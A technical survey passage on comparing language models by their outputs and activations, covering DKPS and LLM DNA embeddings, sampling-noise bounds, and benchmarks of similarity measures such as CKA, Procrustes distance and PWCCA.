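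The result for growing prompt sets is weaker than it looks, because the 2024 proof divides the distance by $m$ where the 2026 construction divides by $\sqrt m$. Suppose the average embeddings of two models differ by a length of 1 on every prompt, so the norm of the difference across $m$ prompts is $\sqrt m$. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ keeps the distance at 1, but dividing by $m$ reduces it to 0.1 for 100 prompts and 0.01 for 10,000. With the 2024 scaling, all the distances shrink to zero as prompts are added, and the estimated map agrees with the exact one because both collapse to a point.

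The 2026 work also bounds the error for finite samples. In outline,

$$\lVert \hat\psi W-\psi\rVert\;\le\;\frac{K}{\sqrt{\lambda_d}}\left(\frac{a\,n}{\sqrt{mr}}+\frac{\Gamma}{r}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the best rotation, $\lambda_d$ is the smallest eigenvalue that the map keeps, and $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the variance of the answers to any prompt. The constant $a$ depends on the answer distributions, and $K$ depends on $d$ and on how unequal the eigenvalues are. The bound holds with probability approaching 1 exponentially as $n$ grows. It assumes that the exact map has exactly $d$ dimensions, that average answers are rarely far from their mean, and that the noise term in brackets is less than half of $\lambda_d$.

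With a fixed set of prompts, the error vanishes if $r$ grows faster than $n^2$ and the factor in front of the brackets stays bounded. If $\lambda_d$ grows in proportion to $n$, the bound goes to zero as long as $r$ grows faster than $n$. More prompts shrink the term $n/\sqrt{mr}$ but not $\Gamma/r$, so adding prompts does not bring the bound to zero if each prompt is answered only once. The bound also suggests a test for change. If every estimated vector lies within $\kappa$ of its exact position, two models whose estimated vectors are more than $2\kappa$ apart must have different exact vectors. The test requires knowing $\kappa$, which depends on constants that are hard to determine for a real model.

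Acharyya and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with two prompts. For a collection of 35 models with only four distinct sets of average answers, the error was 0.0064 and the bound 0.0101. They set $r$, the number of answers per prompt, to $n^{2.75}$, or about 17,600, and drew the answers with replacement from a pool of 5,623. In simulations the bound held in all 100 runs at every collection size, but they had set one of its constants to 0.0005 by hand. The results are therefore weak evidence of how tight the bound is.

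The 2024 experiments used more ordinary sample sizes. Acharyya and colleagues made 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Chat by placing a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher before every question. They asked up to 174 questions and collected 50 answers to each. The error in the map fell as samples accumulated, and extra questions seemed to help more than extra answers to the same questions. The same pattern appeared with a text-to-image model. They measured error against the map built from all the samples, so the experiments show how quickly the estimate stabilises but don't independently check whether the final map is correct.

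### Predictions from positions on the map

A map of models is useful if a model's neighbours can be used to predict something that nobody has measured about it. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues tested this in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), using one answer per prompt. For a toy task, they made 550 versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, again with sentences about Fisher, half on his statistics and half on his support for eugenics. They used each version's nearest neighbour on the map to predict how often that version would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?", a question outside the probe set. Using more prompts improved the predictions for every number of models tested, but adding models helped little when there were few prompts.

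Their next task involved real changes to the weights. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat 50 times with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, using 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers each time. Half of the training sets included material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data, and a linear classifier had to identify the models trained on it. Ten prompts about politics worked about as well as fifty on topics absent from all the training sets. With ten political prompts, a model's position along the classifier's axis also rose with the amount of political data in its training set (Kendall's rank correlation 0.42). With ten unrelated prompts, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same fine-tuning can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to detect, depending on the prompts.

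Helm and colleagues also predicted toxicity and bias scores for 58 models, many of them fine-tuned or merged from others in the set. With enough prompts, a model's nearest neighbour on the map predicted its scores better than its documented relatives did.

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) used the map to estimate a new model's benchmark score from a few of its answers and the stored answers of other models. The reference set excluded all models from the new model's family. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. "Own score" means the new model's score on the sampled questions alone.

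| Task | Mean of other models | Own score, 16 questions | DKPS, 16 questions | Own score, 64 questions | DKPS, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| MedQA | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MATH | 0.234 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

DKPS does best when there are few questions. But on MATH with 64 questions, its error is nearly twice that of grading the answers, perhaps because two solutions can be worded similarly and still reach different numbers.

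Helm and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference models, the nearest neighbour's score estimates a model's full benchmark score better than the model's own score on the sampled questions does. The proof assumes that the difference between two models' full benchmark scores is at most a constant times the distance between their vectors. Two models with the same vector on the sampled questions must then have the same score on the whole benchmark. This is a strong assumption for a small sample, and the MATH results suggest that it can fail in practice. Sampling noise is less of a concern here, because a model at temperature 0 always picks its most likely token, so one answer per question is enough.

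All of this requires the models to answer a shared set of probes. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) shows that when models have answered entirely different questions, the ordinary form of DKPS cannot do better than predicting the mean score.

### LLM DNA: the ideal vector

Wu and colleagues begin with an idealised model, a function $f$ that gives a score to every possible output text for every input text up to some length. If $\mu(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, the distance between two models is

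$$d_H(f_1,f_2)=\sqrt{\sum_x \mu(x)\,\lVert f_1(x)-f_2(x)\rVert_2^2}$$

A model's DNA is a short vector $\tau_f$ that satisfies a bi-Lipschitz condition. For some constants $c_2>c_1>0$ and every pair of models,

$$c_1\,d_H(f_1,f_2)\;\le\;\lVert\tau_{f_1}-\tau_{f_2}\rVert_2\;\le\;c_2\,d_H(f_1,f_2)$$

The upper limit keeps the vectors of similar models close together, and the lower limit keeps the vectors of different models apart.

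Without a limit on the constants, the condition is easy to satisfy for a finite list of models. Suppose three models are all at distance 1 from one another, and we label them 1, 2 and 10. The labels differ by 1, 8 and 9, so they satisfy the condition with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=9$. The ratio of $c_2$ to $c_1$ determines how faithful the vectors are.

The existence theorem therefore lets the user choose both constants. It rests on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, according to which a random linear projection can shorten very long vectors while roughly preserving all the distances among a finite number of them. For $K$ models, the theorem promises suitable vectors of length

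$$L=O\!\left(\left(\frac{c_2+c_1}{c_2-c_1}\right)^{2}\log K\right)$$

The required length does not depend on the length of the original vectors. The squared factor is 100 when $c_1=0.9$ and $c_2=1.1$, and 4 with the looser values $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=1.5$.

The constant hidden by the $O$ matters at this scale. One common explicit form of the lemma keeps all squared distances within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their original values if $L\ge 4\ln K/(\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3)$. For 305 models, this requires 275 dimensions at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 138 even when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. Wu and colleagues use 128, so this form of the lemma gives no guarantee. However, the lemma covers the worst case over all pairs, and a random Gaussian projection to 128 dimensions typically changes a distance by only about 6%.

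### LLM DNA: the vector in practice

Nobody can score every possible text, so the working method, RepTrace, uses sampled answers.

1. Draw 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public datasets of questions and sentence completions.
2. Draw a random matrix $A$ with $L=128$ rows, and use it for every model.
3. Collect one answer from the model to each prompt.
4. Embed each answer, by default with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.
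5. Join the 600 embeddings end to end in one long vector $E_f$.
6. Compute $\tau_f=AE_f$.

With 4,096 numbers per answer, $E_f$ has about 2.5 million entries. The lemma covers only the final compression from $E_f$ to $\tau_f$. It does not cover the errors from replacing all inputs with 600 prompts, or from replacing a full set of output scores with the embedding of one text.

### Adding a model

In DKPS, multidimensional scaling computes all the vectors together, so adding a model can change the vectors of the others. Suppose models $A$ and $B$ are 2 apart and a one-dimensional map places them at −1 and 1. If model $C$ is added at a distance of 10.05 from both, classical scaling uses the only axis to separate $C$ from the other two, placing $A$ and $B$ together at −3.33 and $C$ at 6.67. The map no longer shows any difference between $A$ and $B$, even though their answers haven't changed.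 A two-dimensional map would preserve all three distances, but its coordinates would still shift.

Helm and colleagues point to out-of-sample techniques that place a new model on an existing map, though slightly less accurately. Another remedy is to use the distances $D_{ii'}$ directly, since each depends on only two models.

In LLM DNA, the matrix $A$ stays fixed, so each vector depends only on that model's own answers and does not change when other models are added. A user needs this stability to compare a service today with a record from last month. EmbedLLM, by contrast, learns its vectors for a fixed set of models and must be retrained when the set grows. LLM DNA's theoretical guarantee still depends on the size of the collection, because $L$ must grow with $\log K$. Wu and colleagues say that 128 dimensions suit roughly 300 models and that a much larger collection may need more.

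### Are 600 prompts enough?

Wu and colleagues justify sampling the prompts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Let $\hat d^2/t$ be the squared distance between two models' answers, averaged over $t$ prompts, and let $C$ be the largest squared distance possible on one prompt. Then

$$P\!\left(\left|\frac{\hat d^2}{t}-d_H^2\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t\varepsilon^2}{C^2}\right)$$

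If the embeddings have unit length, two of them are at most 2 apart, so $C=4$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 600 prompts, the right-hand side is

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\cdot600\cdot0.01}{16}\right)=2e^{-0.75}\approx0.94$$

With 600 prompts, this bound guarantees only that the chance of missing the true value by 0.1 or more is at most 94%. For 95% confidence in a single pair of models, the error tolerance has to be 0.22. Keeping the tolerance at 0.1 with 95% confidence requires $t\ge 800\ln 40$, or about 2,950 prompts, for one pair. For all 46,360 pairs among 305 models to be this accurate at once, with the same confidence, a union bound requires about 11,500 prompts.

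Despite these figures, 600 prompts may be enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the models give identical answers to some prompts and opposite answers to the rest. If the squared distance had a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error over 600 prompts would be only about 0.012. Whether 600 prompts are enough therefore has to be measured. The bound also treats each answer as fixed, so it leaves out the randomness of sampling text.

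### Inheritance and rare behaviour

Wu and colleagues derive two properties from the bi-Lipschitz condition: inheritance, meaning that a model and its descendants have similar vectors, and genetic determinism, meaning that models with similar vectors behave alike. Inheritance follows from the condition's upper bound, because if $d_H(f_1,f_2)<\varepsilon/c_2$, the vectors are less than $\varepsilon$ apart.

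Wu and colleagues define evolution as any operation that moves a model by less than a threshold, and they count fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning as examples. Their inheritance theorem therefore shows that small changes in behaviour produce small changes in the vector. It does not establish whether a particular fine-tuning run stays below a useful threshold, which has to be tested empirically. A model fine-tuned to answer everything in French is a descendant in the ordinary sense, but it could lie farther from its base model than an unrelated English-speaking model does.

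Genetic determinism is also limited, because $d_H$ averages over inputs and so gives little weight to rare differences in behaviour. If two models differ on only one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 600 prompts has a 94% chance of containing none of the prompts on which they differ. Even the exact distance would be small, since with unit-length embeddings its square would be at most 0.0004. Similar vectors are therefore evidence of similar behaviour on common inputs, but they cannot rule out a backdoor that responds to a rare trigger. The same limit applies to DKPS.

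### Detecting related models

The main experiments cover 305 language models from 153 organisations, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, documents the origins of some of them, and Wu and colleagues used this information to identify 83 related pairs. They added 83 random pairs as unrelated examples. They then trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random seeds. They compared their method with PhyloLM, which uses the opening tokens or characters of models' outputs.

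| Test | Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs | PhyloLM | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| all pairs | LLM DNA, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.919 | 0.979 |
| all pairs | LLM DNA, MPNet embeddings | 0.932 | 0.990 |
| all pairs | LLM DNA, BGE embeddings | 0.934 | 0.992 |
| random-word prompts | LLM DNA, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.949 | 0.987 |
| no chat template | LLM DNA, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.930 | 0.994 |
| one shared tokenizer | PhyloLM | 0.755 | 0.760 |
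| one shared tokenizer | LLM DNA, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.834 | 0.926 |

LLM DNA has a large advantage over PhyloLM, but the differences among its versions on all pairs are too small to interpret, because each test set has only about 33 pairs and a single error changes accuracy by 3 percentage points. Random pairs are also easy to classify, since two models picked from 305 usually belong to different families. In a harder test by Wu and colleagues on models that share the Qwen2 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, accuracy fell to between 0.834 and 0.869, depending on the embedding model.

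They attribute many of the false alarms to gaps in the documentation. This explanation is convincing for most of their 15 published examples, which pair one Qwen model with another or with a likely derivative. But three of the pairs match models from different families, including a Falcon model with a Qwen coding model, and these look like ordinary mistakes.

The random-word prompts, each a list of 100 unrelated words, identified related models as well as real questions did, so prompts need not make sense for tracing a model's origin. The DKPS experiment on political data suggests that the topic of the prompts does matter for finding out what fine-tuning taught a model, since it made a large difference there. Leaving out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn for an instruction-tuned model, raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

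In another test, Wu and colleagues computed the distances between models twice, once with prompts from SQuAD and CommonsenseQA and once with prompts from HellaSwag and Winogrande, using 200 prompts each time. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78. They conclude that the structure does not depend on the sampled data, but this is too strong, because one set of distances accounts for only about 61% of the variance in the other. The broad layout stays similar when the prompts change, but the ranking of close neighbours may not.

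Performance was poor with 4 dimensions and levelled off at about 128. Neither the size of the models nor cutting each answer's embedding to as few as 4 numbers before joining the embeddings made much difference. The vectors also helped with routing, or choosing which model should answer each question. Routing with them gave a correct answer 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for EmbedLLM's learned vectors and 60.7% for always using the best single model.

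Wu and colleagues built a family tree with neighbour-joining, a method from biology that keeps the total branch length small. The tree grouped known families together and roughly followed their order of release. They took the longer branches of Qwen and Gemma as a sign that these families evolved faster than Llama. But neighbour-joining produces a tree from any table of distances, so the tree is better evidence for the groupings than for ancestry or speed of evolution.

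### Was sampling noise measured?

To see how fine-tuning changes the vector, Wu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama3-8B-Instruct on sets of maths problems. The new vector was 0.69 away from the original after 10 examples and 0.80 away after 10,000. They interpret this as a sharp early change followed by slow growth.

Wu and colleagues do not report the distance between two runs of the unchanged model. By default the method takes one answer per prompt at temperature 0.7, so the text is partly random. A large, constant amount of noise would produce the same pattern as a sharp early change. If noise accounted for the whole 0.69, training on 10,000 examples would have moved the vector only about 0.40, because the squares of independent contributions add. The rise from 0.69 to 0.80 suggests that training has some effect, but the experiment cannot show that 10 examples moved the vector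 at all.

Wu and colleagues also observe that most stretches of the vector kept their pattern after fine-tuning, and suggest that some may encode particular traits. The construction gives no reason to expect a stretch to encode a trait, since each of the 128 numbers is a random mixture of all 600 answers.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, a paper that shares two authors with LLM DNA, work out how large the noise should be. They take $R$ answers to each of $t$ prompts and average the embeddings for each prompt. Let $V_i$ be the variance of the embedded answers to prompt $i$. If both models have the same variances, the expected squared distance between their measured vectors is

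$$\mathbb E\,\hat d^{\,2}=d^2+\frac{2}{tR}\sum_{i=1}^{t}V_i$$

Suppose two answers from one model to the same prompt have unit-length embeddings with an average cosine of 0.8. Each $V_i$ is then 0.2. With one answer per prompt, two runs of an unchanged model have an expected squared distance of 0.4, or a distance of about 0.63. Four answers per prompt reduce the distance to 0.32, and sixteen to 0.16. More prompts make the noise more predictable but do not reduce it, and they do not shrink the $\Gamma/r$ term in the DKPS bound either. The LLM DNA distances are on a different scale, so 0.63 does not estimate the noise in the LLM DNA distance of 0.69.

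Sampling settings also affect the vectors, and averaging cannot remove this effect. Hu and colleagues ran 41 models 32 times at each of nine settings and measured the separation between the resulting sets of vectors on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 produced an average separation of 0.975, more than the 0.943 between different models from the same family. Someone who compares vectors without knowing the temperature could therefore mistake a changed setting for a changed model.

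One remedy is to store reference vectors for each model at several settings and match an unknown model to the nearest one. In a test on 115 models, with 20 prompts and four answers per prompt, the full DistDNA method, which compares whole distributions of answers, identified the right model 81.3% of the time. A simpler version that compares average answers without random projection reached 80.4%, and a version of LLM DNA adapted to use the same averages reached 73.7%. Most of the improvement over LLM DNA therefore came from dropping the projection, even though the adapted version kept 512 dimensions, four times the usual number. Compression that works well for recognising model families can obscure differences between closely related models.

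## Controlled tests of activation similarity measures

Linear CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can give conflicting results for the same two networks, and knowing their invariances does not show which result to trust. Researchers therefore test the measures on networks whose relationship they know in advance. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to establish what the correct result should be. The first is to train groups of networks differently and require a measure to score two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The second is to compare the networks' outputs and require the measured difference between activations to be larger when the outputs differ more. The assumptions behind both methods can fail, because networks trained differently may still have learned the same thing, and a difference in outputs may come from the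 final classifier rather than from the activations.

### Finding the same layer in another network

In the best-known early test, from 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, starting each copy from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. The right answer was the layer at the same depth, which guessing would find about one time in ten. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%, while the versions of CCA, including SVCCA, scored between 1.4% and 15.1%.

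This result helped make CKA the usual choice, but CCA did not fail on every architecture. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did better than chance, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed most others. ReSi later ran a related test of whether layers within a single network score as less similar the farther apart they are. One of the measures it tested, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. Its rank correlation with distance was 1.00 on the language model BERT but 0.11 on an image classifier. For linear CKA, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.87.

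Matching layers also tests only whether a measure is unaffected by random initialization. A measure could pass by tracking depth alone and still miss a change in what the network can do. Kornblith and colleagues checked CKA against classification accuracy in a network eight times deeper than their original. CKA scored more than half of the layers as very similar to the last one. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as the CKA scores suggested.

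### Sensitivity to lost abilities

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) required a similarity measure to be both sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that do not.

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other model than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance could distinguish the other model's matching layer from layers in the same network only when those layers were four or five layers away.

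To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, and trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining directions. They counted the removal as detectable once it changed a measure's score more than a change of random seed did. PWCCA detected it after about 55% of the directions were removed, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. Linear CKA detected it only at 97%, when about 23 of the 768 directions remained and accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

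The formula for CKA explains this. If $Y$ is a copy of $X$ with some directions removed, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of nine others. Removing the nine deletes 47% of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced activations is still $\sqrt{100/109}\approx0.96$. The cosine of the Procrustes angle, which uses the variances without squaring them, falls to 0.73.

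Ding and colleagues then quantified the test by taking the most accurate network in each set as a reference and correlating every other network's distance from it with the difference in accuracy between the two. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means that distance and accuracy gap rank the networks identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| What varied among the language models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
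|---|---|---|---|---|
| random seed and layer | sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| random seed and number of directions removed | sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| seed of fine-tuning only | trap sentences (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The HANS row is the most relevant to fine-tuning. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from a single BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The activations came only from ordinary sentences, so a probe set can carry some information about behaviour it does not directly test. But the correlation is moderate, and it almost disappeared on the numerical test,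 where the models also differed in their pretraining. It may instead have dropped because accuracy varied less in the later tests.

### Moving one input

A high CKA score can hide a loss of function. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that a low score can appear without any change of function at all. They take a set of activations $X$, centred on zero, and shift the activations of a subset $S$ by the same distance in the same direction. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs in $S$, at most one half. As the shift grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

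$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which equals the number of neurons if the variance is equal in all directions and 1 if all the variance is in a single direction.

The four points used earlier were (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If only the first moves, then $\rho=1/4$ and $D=2$, so CKA's limit is $\tfrac13\sqrt2\approx0.47$. Moving that point to (10, 0) lowers CKA to 0.55. If the next layer uses only the second neuron, the network's output does not change for any of the four inputs. The effect gets stronger with more data. Among 1,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 25, moving a single input of average length can lower CKA from 1 towards 0.005.

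Davari and colleagues also show that one can move a whole class of inputs away from another without changing the boundary between them or the width of the gap there. CKA then falls, even though the same linear classifier still sorts the inputs correctly. They also trained networks to have either a high or a low CKA score, with little effect on behaviour.

Dominant inputs also arise in ordinary training, without deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite work on large image networks in which long runs of layers had nearly identical CKA scores. That work traced the pattern to a few inputs with similar features. A user can check for this by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score. Measures based on nearest neighbours are less sensitive to such inputs, because moving one input affects only its own list of neighbours and the few lists that included it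 before or after the move.

### Twenty-four measures, six tests

Most of these studies compared a handful of measures on one or two kinds of network. ReSi covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare networks that differ only in random seed, to check whether similarity in activations tracks similarity in accuracy or in output probabilities. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks that were trained differently. In the first of these, the groups differ in the proportion of random labels they learned from; in the second, in how reliably a shortcut (an artificial feature in the training data) gave away the right label; and in the third, in the amount of augmentation (altered copies of training examples). The last test checks whether a measure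 reflects the order of a network's layers.

The table shows results for BERT on film review sentiment. Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap in the two networks. Aligned cosine similarity rotates one set of activations to fit the other and averages the cosine between each input's two vectors. The three tests with groups use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair of networks from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. With five groups of five networks, random guessing would give about 0.17. The other tests use rank correlations, where a negative value means that the measure tended to change in the opposite direction from the one expected.

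| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard | Aligned cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| order of layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

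Four of the five measures lead on at least one test. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but does worst on every other test. Linear CKA ranked first among the 24 measures over all language tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used, did best on images. Procrustes distance, the most consistent measure in the 2021 tests, stayed in the top half but never ranked first.

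How the activations are prepared can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they scale both sets of activations to the same overall size. The version in the table does this and scores 0.49 on random labels. The version that keeps the original sizes scores 0.86, so in this case the size of the activations carried information about the training. On augmentation, keeping the original sizes lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.43.

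ReSi is better evidence than the earlier tests because it is much broader. However, it uses only the last layer before the output, all its tasks are classification, and its largest language model, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Its two tests based on outputs compare ten networks at a time, which gives 45 overlapping pairs, so small differences between measures on these tests mean little.

### Similarity by chance

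All these tests compare scores with one another. Interpreting a single score also requires knowing what unrelated networks would score, which can be far from zero for linear CKA. CKA compares two tables of dot products, one for each network, and the diagonal cells hold each input's dot product with itself. These values are always positive, so they raise the score even when the two networks have nothing in common.

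Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this baseline grows in proportion to $d/n$, the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. For independent random activations with equal variance in all directions, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. For a Llama-3.1-8B layer, which has 4,096 activations, this gives 0.80 with 1,000 prompts and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but wider models still tend to look more alike just because they are wider.

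Nearest-neighbour measures have a much lower baseline. If each of $n$ inputs has $k$ nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks share on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of them, regardless of the networks' width. For 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is about 1%.

Depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, as they often do. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores produced by chance is higher than a typical one.

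Gröger and colleagues correct for width as follows.

1. Compute the ordinary score $s$ for $X$ and $Y$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activations in one network face those of a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, for example 200.
3. Sort the $K+1$ scores, including the original, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201.
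4. Rescale the original score, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible value (1 for CKA):

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything up to 0.80 becomes 0. Identical activations still score 1.

To correct the best match over many layers, one applies the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps only the highest. One repeats this with different shuffles and sets the threshold from the resulting highest scores. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because in simulations with unrelated models of up to 128 layers, the best corrected score still rose with the number of layers.

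In the simulations, the correction brought the scores of unrelated activations to zero and kept false alarms at or below the intended 5%. For CKA, it closely matched formulas derived to remove the bias directly. One existing estimator, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), sets the diagonals of the two tables to zero. Shuffling has the advantage of working for any measure, but it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a probe set contains several prompts from each of a few documents, the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

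Using more inputs reduces the underlying problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

We learn very little from finding that a base model and its fine-tuned version beat the shuffled scores, because the two models are obviously related. The difference that a new random seed produces, which Ding and colleagues used, is a more useful baseline.

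### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rise with the models' size. But larger models are usually both wider and deeper, which raises chance similarity, so their scores would rise somewhat even if their representations had no more in common.

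Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of language and vision models. The ratio $d/n$ reached 8. Raw CKA again rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After the correction, the correlation was 0.45 and the scores no longer increased systematically with size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for the share of common nearest neighbours. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result, although the trend in shared neighbours appeared only with the larger video models.

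The corrected results still support a weaker claim, which Gröger and colleagues call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. As models become more capable, their representations increasingly place the same inputs close together, but the distances between inputs do not become more alike. A version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no alignment after correction, so even among nearby inputs the similarity is in rank, not distance.

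The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. With up to eight times as many neurons as inputs, the threshold for CKA can be so high that moderate similarity would be hard to detect, and a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is evidence of convergence, not whether convergence occurs. Repeating the test with tens of thousands of inputs would lower the threshold and make a negative result more convincing. The language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, are also several generations old.

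### Comparing the outputs instead

Functional measures compare networks' outputs, so they don't require activations or a decision about whether to treat rotated activations as equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues survey these measures for classifiers. The simplest is the difference in accuracy, which can be zero even when two models make entirely different mistakes. Disagreement, the share of inputs on which the models give different answers, avoids this problem and doesn't require correct labels.

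Disagreement between two models is hard to judge without knowing how accurate they are. Two models with error rates $e$ and $e'$ must disagree on at least $|e-e'|$ of the inputs and can disagree on at most $e+e'$, or on all of them if that sum exceeds 1. Min-max normalisation places the observed disagreement $D$ within this range. Cohen's kappa instead corrects for $p_e$, the agreement expected if the models chose their answers independently but each used every answer as often as it actually does. The table applies the measures to two models that disagree on 10% of the inputs.

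| Measure | Formula | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference in accuracy | $\lvert e-e'\rvert$ | 0 | 0 |
| disagreement | $D$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| error-corrected disagreement | $D/e$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| min-max normalised disagreement | $\dfrac{D-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}$ | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Cohen's kappa, ten equally common answers | $1-\dfrac{D}{1-p_e}$ | 0.89 | 0.89 |

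Disagreement of 10% is half the maximum possible for the accurate pair but only an eighth for the weaker pair, so the weaker models share most of their mistakes. Kappa is the same for both pairs because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

All of these measures need only the models' chosen answers. If the models' output probabilities are available, one can instead average the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them over the probe set. For a group of models, the survey also describes ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. If each pair among three models disagrees on 10% of yes-or-no questions, ambiguity is 15%, because each question they disagree on splits them two against one and so counts as a disagreement for two of the three pairs.

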